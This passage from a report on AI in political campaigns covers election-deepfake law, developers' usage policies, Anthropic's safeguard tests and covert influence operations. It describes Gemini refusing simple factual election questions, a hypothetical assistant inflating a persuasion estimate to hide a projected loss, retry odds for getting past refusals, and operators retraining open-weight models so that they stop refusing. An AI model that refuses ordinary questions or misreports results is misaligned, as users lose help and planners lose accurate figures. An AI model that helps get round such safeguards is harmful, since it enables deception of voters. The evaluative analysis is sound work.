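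The ruling followed a case that January, when thousands of voters got a call in an imitation of President Biden's voice two days before New Hampshire's Democratic primary, encouraging them not to vote. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had arranged it. Starks (2024) wrote in *Statement of Commissioner Geoffrey Starks* that making the call took an acquaintance, publicly available software and $150. The AAPC condemned the call "if these facts are verified", mainly because it was deceptive.

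The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) fined Kramer $6 million under the Truth in Caller ID Act, which forbids faking a caller's number in order to cause harm. The law applied because the calls had displayed the number of a New Hampshire political operative, and it wouldn't have applied if Kramer had used his own. New Hampshire also brought criminal charges, including impersonating a candidate. Fortune (2024) reported that Kramer denied suppressing turnout and pointed out that Biden had won easily as a write-in candidate. A jury acquitted Kramer on all counts in June 2025.

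The case is more useful for deciding who is responsible when several people and a piece of software produce a message. The FCC considers all the circumstances and treats someone as the caller if he was deeply enough involved in placing the call. Someone else had operated the AI, but that didn't protect Kramer. As the law firm Perkins Coie explains, he admitted writing the script, hiring the man who cloned the voice and choosing the number.

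### The Federal Election Commission and Congress

The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, has done little about AI. The law firm Wiley's *7 Tips for Leveraging Artificial Intelligence While Managing Risks in Political Campaigns* (2024) reports that the FEC declined to start work on a rule in May 2023, and that several commissioners said they had no authority to regulate deepfakes. After taking public comments, the FEC again decided against a new rule in September 2024. It instead issued an interpretation that the existing ban on "fraudulent misrepresentation" applies whatever technology a campaign uses.

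That ban is narrow. It stops candidates and their agents from pretending to speak for an opponent in a damaging way, as with a fake press release on the opponent's letterhead. It may not cover a deepfake in an ad that openly names the challenger as its sponsor, since nobody would think the incumbent had put it out. The ban also doesn't cover the independent outside groups that put out much of the riskiest material, though a separate rule on fundraising does apply to them.

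S. 1213, the U.S. Senate's *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2025), would fill much of this gap by prohibiting the distribution of materially deceptive AI-generated audio or visual media about federal candidates. The bill has sponsors from both parties, including Amy Klobuchar and Josh Hawley. LegiScan's *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2025) lists no action after the bill's referral to the Rules Committee on 31 March 2025. It will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

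People sometimes confuse this bill with other deepfake bills that have got further. In June 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee approved a bill that would make platforms remove unlicensed deepfakes of people, as Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reported. On 30 September, Senator Ted Cruz blocked a bill that would let people sue over deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

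### State deepfake laws in court

Most American law on election deepfakes comes from the states. Texas and California passed the first statutes in 2019, and AAPC's *A Practical Guide for Campaigns Navigating Synthetic Media Laws*, from about October 2025, counts 26 states with such laws. Many of the laws apply only for a set period before an election, require some intent to deceive, and let the target ask a court to stop the ad. Many also exempt ads that carry a disclaimer, so a labelled deepfake can be legal in a state and still get an AAPC member expelled.

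Judges have blocked some of these laws, including two that California passed in 2024. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove deceptive election content. Judge John Mendez held that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. An appeal was before the Ninth Circuit in March 2026, when the WLF's *The Babylon Bee v. Bonta* (2026) urged the court to uphold his ruling. AB 2839 applied to the people who distribute such content. Mendez struck it down on free speech grounds in August 2025, after a satirical website, a blogger and a political commentator challenged it (The Washington Times, 2025).

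The Montana case is more recent and closer to ordinary campaigning. A political committee added pride flags and preferred pronouns to photographs of candidates for its flyers. Three candidates complained, and the state's Commissioner of Political Practices opened an investigation. According to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026), the state's deepfake law requires disclaimers on negative political ads with AI-generated content.

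On 16 September 2026, Judge Susan Watters blocked Montana from enforcing the law against the committee and its treasurer. According to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, she found that the law restricts speech based on its content and viewpoint. Such a law must pass "strict scrutiny", meaning it must serve a compelling interest and be narrowly tailored to it. She accepted that protecting elections is a compelling interest but held that the law was too broad. The order is preliminary and protects only the plaintiffs, so the state can still enforce the law against everyone else.

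Some deepfake laws could still be valid. A law against cloning an official's voice to announce a false polling date would be much narrower than Montana's and would probably have a better chance of being upheld.

### European Union law

The EU regulates how campaigns advertise more than what they say. Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising has applied since 10 October 2025. Each ad must carry a label that identifies it as political, names the sponsor and the election, and discloses any targeting. A linked notice gives details such as the amount spent. If an AI system helped choose who saw an online ad, its viewers must be able to find that out.

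A campaign may use personal data to target online political ads only if the people targeted supplied the data themselves and explicitly consented to its use for political advertising. Even with consent, nobody may profile them using what EU privacy law calls special categories of data, which include health, ethnicity, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. Parties can still write to their own members and newsletter subscribers. Fines can reach 6% of annual income or turnover. Google and Meta stopped selling political ads in the EU rather than comply.

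The break-in message would be illegal as an online ad in the EU. The campaign bought its list of anxious people from a vendor, so the people on it neither provided their data for this use nor consented to it. A label like "anxious" may also count as health data. Targeting a list of people over 55 would require their consent too, although age isn't a special category of data.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, instead sorts systems by risk. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election" or referendum, or how people vote. Providers may still offer these systems, but they must register them, manage risks, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible.

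The same entry exempts systems "to the output of which natural persons are not directly exposed", such as tools that organise or optimise a campaign administratively or logistically. A program that plans canvassing routes is clearly exempt. One that reads the legislative journal for an opposition researcher very probably is too, even though its mistakes may end up in an ad. A chatbot built to persuade voters isn't exempt. A targeting model is a harder case. Voters never see the scores it gives them, so the wording seems to exempt it, but choosing which voters get which message is hardly a logistical task. It is also unclear whether voters are "directly exposed" to a model's output when a staffer changes two words of a text it drafted before sending it.

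Whether a system counts as high-risk depends on what its provider intends it for, so a general-purpose assistant like ChatGPT doesn't become high-risk just because a campaign manager asks it for a slogan. But a company that turns a general-purpose model into a voter persuasion tool takes on the provider's duties.

These duties were due to start in August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, which include elections, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will therefore not be in force for France's presidential election in spring 2027. The Act's separate duties to tell people they are talking to an AI and to disclose deepfakes have applied since August 2026.

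The Act has also banned some manipulation since February 2025. The ban covers deceptive techniques and the exploitation of weaknesses due to age, disability or social or economic situation, but only if they distort behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It is unclear whether a vote cast for bad reasons counts as significant harm.

### Why the law allows what the codes condemn

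The table applies these rules to the five invented campaign acts, assuming each message goes out online. No court or ethics committee has considered these acts, and some of the answers are debatable.

| | AAPC code | US law | EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dam ad | Allowed if documented | Legal | Legal with a label |
| Insulin text | Breaks the pledge on misleading attacks | Legal | Needs a label, and consent for targeting |
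| Break-in message | No pledge clearly applies | Generally legal | Illegal |
| Two promises | No pledge clearly applies | Legal | Needs labels, and consent for targeting |
| Chatbot | No pledge clearly applies | Depends on the state | Must disclose the AI and the sponsor |

The insulin text is legal in the United States because the First Amendment protects most political speech, including much that is false. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court held that a public official can win a libel case only by proving that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), it refused to treat lies as a category of unprotected speech. Federal law also bars broadcasters from censoring candidates' own ads.

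The main reason is distrust of whoever would do the judging. Ohio used to let a state commission rule on false campaign statements. A federal appeals court struck down the law in 2016, partly because campaigns could time complaints to hurt a rival just before the vote. The Montana committee had to respond, during a campaign, to an official investigation of complaints that the commissioner later said he would dismiss.

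In Britain it is an offence to make false statements of fact about a candidate's personal character or conduct, and in 2010 an election court removed Phil Woolas from Parliament for doing so. The offence doesn't cover false claims about policy, the subject of most campaign arguments.

The First Amendment limits governments, so it doesn't stop the AAPC from expelling a member for a flyer that Montana can't punish, or an AI developer from having its model refuse to write such a flyer. The argument for legal tolerance therefore doesn't show that an assistant should write whatever is legal. Some of the distrust behind that argument still applies to developers, because a campaign would have no court in which to challenge a developer's mistaken idea of what is misleading. A refusal is easiest to defend when it depends on something the campaign and the developer can both check, like the missing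 $50 vote.

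## What AI developers and advertising platforms allow, and how well their rules hold

Even when a campaign can lawfully text the insulin claim to thousands of voters, doing so may break the rules of the company whose AI wrote it. AI developers set these rules in published usage policies and can suspend customers who ignore them. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, both broadly prohibited political campaigning. OpenAI now mainly restricts the scale of campaign messaging, while Anthropic mainly restricts deception.

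### OpenAI's limit on scale

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "political campaigning", along with lobbying, election interference and demobilisation. OpenAI's help page *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines the term narrowly, as generating or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Without that definition, the ban would also stop a candidate from getting help with a speech.

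So a campaign may use ChatGPT to summarise public records and polls, write staff memos, plan events and analyse data. The campaign may also get help with slogans, speeches, scripts and talking points that a person will deliver. The challenger's researcher may have ChatGPT go through the legislature's journal, and the challenger may have it draft his debate answer on insulin.

The campaign's writer breaks OpenAI's rules when she asks for the text message. OpenAI bans using its models for campaign emails, texts, social media posts, robocalls and personalised ads, and for chatbots that talk to voters, donors or reporters. It also bans using them to decide which voter or donor gets which message. These rules apply even if someone reads each tailored message before it goes out, and they cover volunteers with no formal role in a campaign.

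The size of the audience matters less than the word "scaled" suggests. OpenAI would apparently allow volunteers to read a ChatGPT-drafted phone script to 30,000 voters, because a person speaks the words. The insulin text was going to only 2,300. Translation is another unclear case. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) lists it as a permitted task, but the help page prohibits workflows that adapt scaled messages, and putting a campaign leaflet into Spanish arguably fits both descriptions.

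OpenAI has changed its reason for these limits. In early 2024, it said it was still learning how effective its tools might be at personalised persuasion, and wouldn't allow applications for campaigning until it knew more. Research could in principle answer that question. OpenAI now says that the public, civil society and governments need more time to adapt to AI. That worry is reasonable, but OpenAI gives no date or test for when they will have adapted.

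### Anthropic's move from a ban to rules on deception

Anthropic began with the stricter policy. Its *Preparing for global elections in 2024* (February 2024) justified a ban on campaigning and lobbying on the grounds that generative AI was new. Candidates couldn't use Claude to build chatbots that pretended to be them, and nobody could use it for targeted campaigns. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect that June, prohibited promoting any particular political candidate, party, "issue or position", which, read literally, included writing a letter to a local paper in favour of a bus lane.

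According to Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025), users complained that the blanket ban got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. From 15 September 2025 the company therefore allowed campaign content and banned only uses that were deceptive, disrupted democratic processes or targeted voters. The new policy ruled out "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data". Anthropic described the uses it still prohibited as "misleading or invasive", so it objected to targeting partly on privacy grounds.

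Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compared the two texts and found that the current policy no longer includes that sentence on targeting. The policy took effect on 12 November 2026, nine days after the US midterms, so no American campaign has yet fought a national election under it.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* now has a section on deceptive campaigns, whether political or commercial. Users may not run fake personas, accounts or news outlets, hide who is paying for a message meant to influence public opinion, or spread content through websites that only look independent. They also may not build tools that help others do so. A separate section on elections prohibits misleading information about candidates, fabricated endorsements, undisclosed synthetic media, and mass automated messages to voters that hide their artificial origin.

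Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) traces the section on deceptive campaigns to cases in which state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and news sites. It calls the election changes a refocusing and says most of the year's updates only clarify existing rules. Dropping the targeting ban is more than a clarification, because a campaign that has Claude sort voters by their individual profiles may not break any rule in December, though an explicit rule prohibited this in October.

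Whether it is depends on the data and how the campaign uses them. Anthropic still bans misusing private information such as health data, inferring people's emotions for non-medical purposes, exploiting people because of their age, disability or social or economic situation, and using manipulative techniques that impair decision-making. These rules probably still prohibit the break-in message, which the campaign sent to people because they were anxious, but not an accurate text on insulin prices sent to everyone over 55.

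The surveillance section is harder to interpret. It bars targeting a person without consent by monitoring their online activities, including by analyzing data someone has already collected. Read broadly, this would rule out any microtargeting based on browsing histories. But the section is about surveillance and policing, and a campaign could argue that choosing who sees an ad is neither.

### The same requests under both policies

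The table shows how each policy would apply to some typical campaign requests. "Yes" means a campaign may use the model for the task. Neither company has ruled on these exact cases.

| Request | OpenAI, late 2026 | Anthropic, 2024 | Anthropic, September 2025 | Anthropic, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise an opponent's votes for staff | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Draft the candidate's speech | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
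| Write 200 variants of an accurate attack text | No | No | Probably | Yes |
| Decide which individuals get which message | No | No | No | Depends on the data and the trait |
| Run a chatbot that admits it is an AI and names the campaign | No | No | Probably | Yes |
| Run the "Your Health Neighbor" chatbot | No | No | No | No |
| Text an accurate poll to the opponent's supporters to keep them at home | No | Probably not | Probably | Probably |

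The last row differs because OpenAI bans demobilisation outright, while Anthropic bans discouraging people from voting only when it involves deception or intimidation.

The two versions of the insulin text show most clearly how the policies differ. "She voted against a $35 insulin cap and backed a $50 one" is accurate, but sending it to 2,300 phones breaks OpenAI's campaign rule, while Anthropic would allow it. The original text, which omits the $50 vote, breaks Anthropic's rule on misleading information about candidates even if Claude writes it only once. OpenAI's campaign rule would let a volunteer read that version aloud, though the company's general ban on using its services to deceive people might cover it.

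The two companies also need different information to enforce their rules. OpenAI can tell from its records that an account has asked for 200 variants of a text, but not that someone has copied a paragraph from a permitted speech into a mass email. Anthropic can often spot a fake persona because the user has to describe it to Claude, but it can't tell from a request for the insulin text that the incumbent voted for a $50 cap.

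A campaign suspended by mistake in the last week of October would lose a tool it had planned to use. OpenAI lets customers appeal. Rijo notes that Anthropic can now act when it suspects a violation, whereas before it had to learn of one. Anthropic has also added warnings and usage limits as milder penalties.

### Google, Meta and xAI

The other large American developers have written much less about campaigns, and what they have written is closer to Anthropic's approach. The December 2024 version of Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy forbids misleading claims about democratic processes and impersonation meant to deceive, but does not ban campaigning itself. Google was more cautious with its own chatbot, Gemini, which from early 2024 refused to answer many questions about elections and political figures, including simple factual ones.

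The acceptable use policy for Meta's Llama models, which anyone could download, banned disinformation, impersonation and passing off AI output as human work, but not campaign messages. The January 2025 policy of Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, was shorter and relied mostly on general instructions to obey the law and do no harm. In August 2024, five secretaries of state complained that xAI's chatbot, Grok, had given voters false ballot deadlines, and the company then began directing such questions to Vote.gov.

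These differences matter because consultants can switch tools, and many already use both Gemini and ChatGPT. A writer suspended from one for requesting 200 attack texts can make the same request on the other within a minute.

### How the companies want their models to behave

Usage policies bind customers. OpenAI and Anthropic have also published documents on how their models should respond, and these treat political persuasion somewhat differently.

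Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, a model may write persuasive political content for a general audience, but shouldn't exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group to manipulate their views. For example, it should refuse to write a paragraph to convince Texan parents aged 35 to 45 to be politically apathetic. Because this rule is mainly about manipulation, a model can follow it while its user breaks the usage policy. ChatGPT may write a persuasive case for a challenger, for instance, but the campaign breaks the policy if it emails that text to 50,000 people.

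The Model Spec also covers what a model tells its own user about politics. OpenAI wants ChatGPT to be objective by default, and not to hide relevant facts or viewpoints in order to nudge people in a particular direction.

Anthropic's equivalent document, Claude's constitution, published in January 2026, strictly forbids Claude to manipulate people when it speaks for itself. Claude may appeal to someone's emotions only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, which is much the same test that the dam ad passes. By default, it should also keep its opinions on divisive political questions to itself. But writing a persuasive essay at a user's request doesn't count as lying, since both know the essay argues one side. Whether Claude should help someone persuade others depends instead on the possible harm. Claude can therefore write an attack message without being dishonest, though the harm to misled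 voters can still be a reason to refuse.

### Rules for political advertisers

Google and Meta also sell a large share of the online advertising that campaigns buy, and their advertising rules are more specific than their rules for AI models. Both verify who is buying election ads, show who paid for them and keep the ads in a public archive.

Google decided in November 2019 to let election advertisers choose audiences only by age, gender and location down to the postcode, or by the content people were viewing, because it wanted to increase voters' confidence in political ads. Under those limits, a campaign can't aim a message about break-ins at anxious people. In early 2022, Meta removed options for targeting people by their interest in sensitive subjects such as health, religion and political beliefs, because advertisers might misuse them. It still let campaigns upload their own lists of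 people, and it can't tell from the names alone that a data vendor chose those people for being anxious.

Google and Meta allow AI-generated political ads but require advertisers to disclose some uses of AI. Since November 2023, Google has required a prominent label on election ads in which synthetic content realistically depicts people or events, and Meta introduced a similar requirement in January 2024. Both rules cover realistic AI footage of an event that never happened, such as a dam collapse, but neither requires a label on AI-written text. Meta also barred political advertisers from using its own AI tools to make ads, saying in late 2023 that it wanted to understand the risks first, but they could still upload ads made with other AI tools.

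Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop running political ads in the European Union. It cited the new regulation's broad definition of a political ad and the lack of reliable data on local elections, without which it couldn't be sure of recognising every ad about, say, a mayoral race. Meta followed in July 2025, calling the requirements unworkable. Its ban includes ads on social issues, so charities can no longer run those ads either.

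Parties there can still post for free and write to their subscribers, which suits those that already have a large following. New candidates can no longer pay for attention, so they depend on the platforms' recommendation systems to get it.

OpenAI doesn't accept political ads in ChatGPT either, and says this is consistent with its ban on campaign messaging at scale. None of these advertising rules applies to text messages, including the insulin text.

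### Anthropic's tests of its own models

A written rule shows little about what a model will do. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) provides the most detailed public figures, which cover two then-new models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Test | Opus 4.7 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate responses to 600 election prompts | 100% | 99.8% |
| Appropriate responses in simulated influence operations | 94% | 90% |
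| Political even-handedness | 95% | 96% |

In the first test, Anthropic paired 300 harmful requests, such as ones for election misinformation, with 300 legitimate ones, such as ones for campaign content. The model had to refuse the harmful requests and help with the legitimate ones. This design is sensible because a model that refused everything would score only 50%. Sonnet's score of 99.8% means about one wrong response in 600. Opus made no mistakes, but even if the 300 harmful prompts were a random sample of such requests, its true failure rate on harmful requests could be as high as about 1%.

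The score also depends on whose rules the model is following. Anthropic treats writing campaign content as legitimate, so a model gets credit for some work that OpenAI prohibits. Anthropic has since changed its policy, which no longer includes the targeting ban that was in force in April.

The influence operation test is harder and probably more informative. An influence operation is a coordinated effort to sway opinion that hides who is behind it, and the people running one rarely say so in their first message. Anthropic simulated conversations in which a user worked towards such an operation step by step. Opus responded inappropriately 6% of the time and Sonnet 10%.

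A refusal rate of 94% would not by itself stop a patient operator, because someone who gets a refusal can try again. If each attempt had an independent 6% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 46% of the time. With a 10% chance per attempt, this rises to 65%. Real attempts aren't independent, and a developer may notice an account that keeps trying. Anthropic says that it monitors deployed models and gives them extra instructions, which should reduce the risk further.

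Anthropic also tested whether models could plan and run a whole influence campaign with no human prompting. With their training and safeguards in place, the latest models refused nearly every task. The company then removed the safeguards to measure what the models could do, and only Opus 4.7 and a more powerful model, Mythos Preview, completed more than half of the tasks. Anthropic judged that both would still need a lot of human direction, but the experiment suggests that by April their refusals were preventing work they could partly do.

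The even-handedness test compares how a model responds to requests from opposite political sides. A model that wrote a long defence of one position and a single sentence for the other would score badly. Anthropic published the method and the prompts in November 2025, along with results for its competitors. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 scored 96%, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. Anthropic's Claude graded the responses, which is a reason to treat the scores with caution, though Anthropic's models didn't come first.

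OpenAI's own bias test, from October 2025, uses about 500 prompts. The company estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's real responses showed signs of political bias. The two companies' results can't be compared, because OpenAI counts biased answers among all responses, including nonpolitical ones, while the other company scores pairs of answers to political prompts.

A campaign would also want to know which party the remaining errors favour, which an overall score of 95% doesn't show. If the uneven 5% of paired responses are split equally between the parties, neither has much to complain about, but a party would have reason to complain if nearly all of them favoured its opponent. The test measures how models discuss politics in general, so a model could do well on it and still write sharper attack texts about Republicans than about Democrats, or the reverse.

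Anthropic ran all of these tests on its own models. They are good evidence that the company has made its rules measurable and that its models recognise the kinds of violation it anticipated. They are weaker evidence of how the models respond to people who disguise what they want, and they don't show whether the rules are right. Outsiders can check the even-handedness results using the published prompts. In April, three organisations, including the Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, were also working with Anthropic on a broader review of how its models handle political conversations.

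### Real use and enforcement

Violations seem to be rare among ordinary users. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (October 2026) reported an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51% of US conversations on Claude's consumer app were about elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. Requests that broke the election rules made up about 0.002%.

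In a sample of 250,000, that is about five conversations. A number that small could easily double or halve from one week to the next. The analysis counts only requests that Anthropic's tools recognised as violations. It covers the consumer app, but a firm sending messages in bulk would more likely connect its software directly to the model. One conversation could produce a single misleading post or the plan for a thousand fake accounts.

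Companies have also acted against particular users. In 2023, OpenAI objected to a firm advertising ChatGPT for political use. Futurism's *This is what it took?*, citing the news site Semafor, describes this as the first known time OpenAI had policed how others advertised its technology. In January 2024, OpenAI suspended the developer of Dean.Bot, a chatbot that imitated the Democratic presidential candidate Dean Phillips and was commissioned by a group supporting him. The bot told users that it was an AI, but OpenAI still enforced its rule against campaign chatbots and impersonation.

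The larger cases involve covert influence operations, on which OpenAI has regularly published reports since February 2024. In May 2024 it reported disrupting five, run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel. One Russian group, which OpenAI named Bad Grammar, used OpenAI's models to debug a Telegram bot and to write short political comments to post on Telegram. OpenAI found that its services had not meaningfully increased the audience of any of the five. That August it banned ChatGPT accounts belonging to Storm-2035, an Iranian operation that wrote articles about the US presidential election for websites posing as news outlets, as well as comments for social media. Most of the social media posts got few or no likes, shares or comments.

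Microsoft had publicly described Storm-2035 a week before the ban, and OpenAI used that information in its investigation. OpenAI's reports can't show how many other operations it missed. They are also little evidence of how well it enforces its more unusual rule against openly sponsored campaign messages at scale, because the Russian and Iranian operators would have broken any developer's policy.

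Outside tests suggest that OpenAI has not reliably enforced its rules on ordinary campaign requests. In August 2023 The Washington Post asked ChatGPT for a message urging suburban women in their forties to vote for Donald Trump. ChatGPT wrote one, although OpenAI's rules at the time prohibited such targeted material. Before the 2024 election, researchers at the Mozilla Foundation used an ordinary ChatGPT subscription to make personalised campaign ads for several invented voters in about five minutes. They concluded that OpenAI wasn't enforcing its policy.

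Both tests are old and measured only whether the model would write the message. OpenAI might have suspended the accounts if the testers had then made thousands of ads. Still, in later experiments, models also complied fully when researchers asked them to persuade people, so a campaign that breaks the scale rule probably won't find out from a refusal.

Consultants' own reports suggest the same. Most say they use ChatGPT, and drafting copy is among the most common campaign uses of AI. Some of that copy is for speeches, which OpenAI allows, but much of it probably ends up in emails, texts and posts, which OpenAI doesn't allow. Public reports of OpenAI suspending an American campaign for this are hard to find. The rule may deter large vendors, which could lose contracts, more than it deters junior staffers with $20 subscriptions.

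### Open-weight models

All of this enforcement depends on the developer running the model. When someone uses ChatGPT, the request goes to OpenAI's computers, where software can flag it and staff can close the account. But the developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produced, so anyone with suitable hardware can download them and run the model privately. The developer doesn't see those requests and has no account to close.

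The licence may still prohibit disinformation, as Llama's did, and the developer could sue a user who breaks it. But the developer would first have to identify the user and prove which model wrote the text. Training the model to refuse doesn't solve the problem either, because people can retrain an open-weight model on a modest set of examples so that it stops refusing, or use a version that someone else has already retrained and shared.

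At least one influence operation has taken this route. In September 2025 the security company Recorded Future reported that CopyCop, a pro-Russian network of fake news sites, no longer relied on Western AI providers. It was writing its articles with modified versions of Meta's Llama 3 on its own servers, so closing its ChatGPT accounts would not have stopped it.

The best open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by months. Some models that anyone can download in December 2026 are therefore probably about as capable as Opus 4.7 was in April, when it completed more than half of Anthropic's influence operation tasks with its safeguards removed. Much older models can write a convincing text message, which takes far less ability.

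Developers' rules still affect most campaigns, because few want to run their own servers. Many get open-weight models through hosting companies, which can see requests and set their own terms, though a small host may have nobody reviewing requests. A rule can also discourage a consultant with a reputation to protect, even if she knows how to evade it. People who have already decided to deceive voters are the least likely to be deterred, since they can switch to a private model and may already be hiding their identity.

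Watermarks have the same weakness. OpenAI adds an invisible marker called SynthID to images its tools generate, and is previewing a site where anyone can check for it. The marker would show that an image of the incumbent sneering at diabetics came from OpenAI's tools, but an image without it could be a real photograph or the output of an open-weight model that adds no marker.

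## Giving strategic advice and testing it on simulated voters

OpenAI and Anthropic let campaigns use their models for internal planning, so a strategist can ask an assistant to draft a whole campaign plan. Much of a plan is simple arithmetic, which current models rarely get wrong, but many of the numbers going into it are guesses.

### A plan for the insulin race

The challenger from the insulin example is running in a district with 60,000 registered voters. Suppose 10,000 of his 12,500 supporters vote in every election, and the other 2,500 vote only sometimes.

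| Step | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Registered voters | 60,000 | Public record |
| Turnout | 50%, or 30,000 votes | Guess, from the last three similar elections |
| Votes needed to win | 15,001 | Arithmetic |
| Supporters who always vote | 10,000 | Voting history is public, but their support is an estimate |
| Occasional supporters who will vote anyway | 1,500 of 2,500 | Guess |
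| Votes still needed | 3,501 | Arithmetic |
| Undecided people who will vote | 6,000 | Estimate from canvassing |
| Share of them he needs | 58% | Arithmetic |

The remaining 12,500 voters support the incumbent. If the undecided voters split evenly, she wins by 15,500 votes to 14,500.

The challenger has $100,000 left. Reminding his 2,500 occasional supporters to vote costs $6 each, or $15,000, and visiting and writing to the 6,000 undecided voters costs $10 each, or $60,000. He sets aside $10,000 for a poll and keeps $15,000 in reserve. He can confirm the prices with vendors but can only estimate the effects in advance. Suppose the reminders bring out an extra 4 in every 100 occasional supporters, and the visits and letters move 3 in every 100 undecided voters from the incumbent to him. The reminders then produce 100 votes at $150 each. The visits and letters produce 180 votes at about $333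 each, but each of those votes also takes one away from the incumbent, so closing the gap by one vote costs about $167.

On these assumptions, the plan loses by 540 votes, and an assistant should say so at the top of the memo. It could easily hide the loss by raising the persuasion guess from 3 in 100 to 8 in 100, which would give a projected 60-vote win, and nobody on the campaign could prove the new guess wrong.

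Suppose turnout is 10% higher, at 33,000 votes. (Ten percentage points higher would be 36,000, so it is worth checking which the assistant calculated.) The challenger needs 16,501 votes, but his chances depend mostly on who the 3,000 extra voters are. If they all support the incumbent, he needs 83% of the undecided voters and will almost certainly lose. If they are 1,000 of his supporters, 1,000 of the incumbent's and 1,000 undecided people, he needs 57% of the undecided, slightly less than before. In that case, all his occasional supporters are already voting, so the $15,000 for reminders would gain him no votes, and he should spend $10,000 of it on the additional undecided voters.

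A good assistant would show several such cases and label the guesses. The most important guess here is how many undecided voters the insulin message would win over. A pollster could test that, but only 0.5 to 2% of Americans now answer pollsters' calls and texts, which makes polls slow and expensive. Some campaigns therefore ask simulated voters.

### How simulated voters work

*AI polls are fake polls*, an April 2026 article on Nate Silver's forecasting site, describes the simplest way to poll simulated voters. Someone gives a language model a demographic profile and has it answer a survey question as that person, then repeats this with a few thousand different profiles and adds up the answers.

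In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) describe a more elaborate version in unusual detail. They did the work for Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in simulations failing, but they published their prompts.

The team began with 1,000 adult citizens from anonymised Census Bureau records, which gave each simulated person a real combination of age, sex, race, education, income and location. The records contain no political information, so the team used about 15,000 real survey interviews to predict each person's party, ideology, 2024 vote, personal finances and main source of news. One profile is of a Black man in South Carolina, aged 45 to 64 and earning under $25,000, who is a very liberal independent and didn't vote in 2024.

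Next, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answer 16 questions as each person. The model had to reason about the profile and then give a probability for every possible answer, such as 65% approve, 30% disapprove and 5% don't know. The prompt also specified how common "don't know" should be, for example 18 to 35% on obscure policies. Those rates may well be realistic, but setting them in the prompt means the researchers supplied part of the result.

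Finally, they weighted the answers to match the mix of people in the adult population. If graduates make up 30% of the simulated people but 35% of adults, each graduate's answers count about 1.17 times. Weighting doesn't correct any errors the model makes about what graduates think.

Instead of having a model role-play individual voters, one can ask it what share of a group would give each answer. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) compared the two methods on 84 policy questions from a survey of about 60,000 Americans. The direct estimate was closer to the real answers in 77% of 1,680 comparisons, and took one request instead of twenty. The role-played people agreed with each other far too much. The study used only GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

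### How campaigns use Aaru and MiroFish

Aaru, a start-up founded in 2024, is the best-known seller of simulated voters. According to Axios, Republican strategists use it to ask simulated voters about candidates and President Trump's handling of issues, and to predict how people will respond to ads. They like it because it is much faster and cheaper than polling. In 2024, Semafor's *No people, no problem* reported that an Aaru poll used around 5,000 simulated people, took at most a minute and a half, and cost less than a tenth as much as a human survey. The company said that one California campaign relied mainly on Aaru for its polling.

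Roytburg (2026), in *A 21-year-old cofounder's sales pitch to clients*, reports that Aaru builds its simulated people from data such as demographic records, card purchases and food delivery orders. Aaru says its simulation of New York's mayoral primary came within 2,000 votes of the final count, but admits that it failed to predict what individual figures such as Trump would do. It did less well in the 2024 presidential election. The day before the vote, it had Kamala Harris ahead in Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and she lost all four. But it gave her only a 50.5% chance of winning overall, close to Silver's 48.2%. Aaru doesn't publish how its system works, so outsiders can't check whether it has improved.

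MiroFish forecasts how opinion changes. Axios reports that Republican operatives give it polls and news stories and ask how an event, such as the end of the Iran war, would affect voters. *The Simulation of Democracy*, a student paper (Mio, 2026), describes a MiroFish simulation of Hungary's parliamentary election in which 45 simulated voters with different beliefs and media habits argued with and persuaded each other over 100 rounds. Letting them interact could in principle capture how opinions spread, but it could also allow one simulated voter's unrealistic answer to influence the other 44.

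Democratic campaigns may be using simulated voters too. John Hagner, a Democratic pollster, told Silver's site that anyone doing so was "keeping it incredibly quiet".

### How accurate the simulations are

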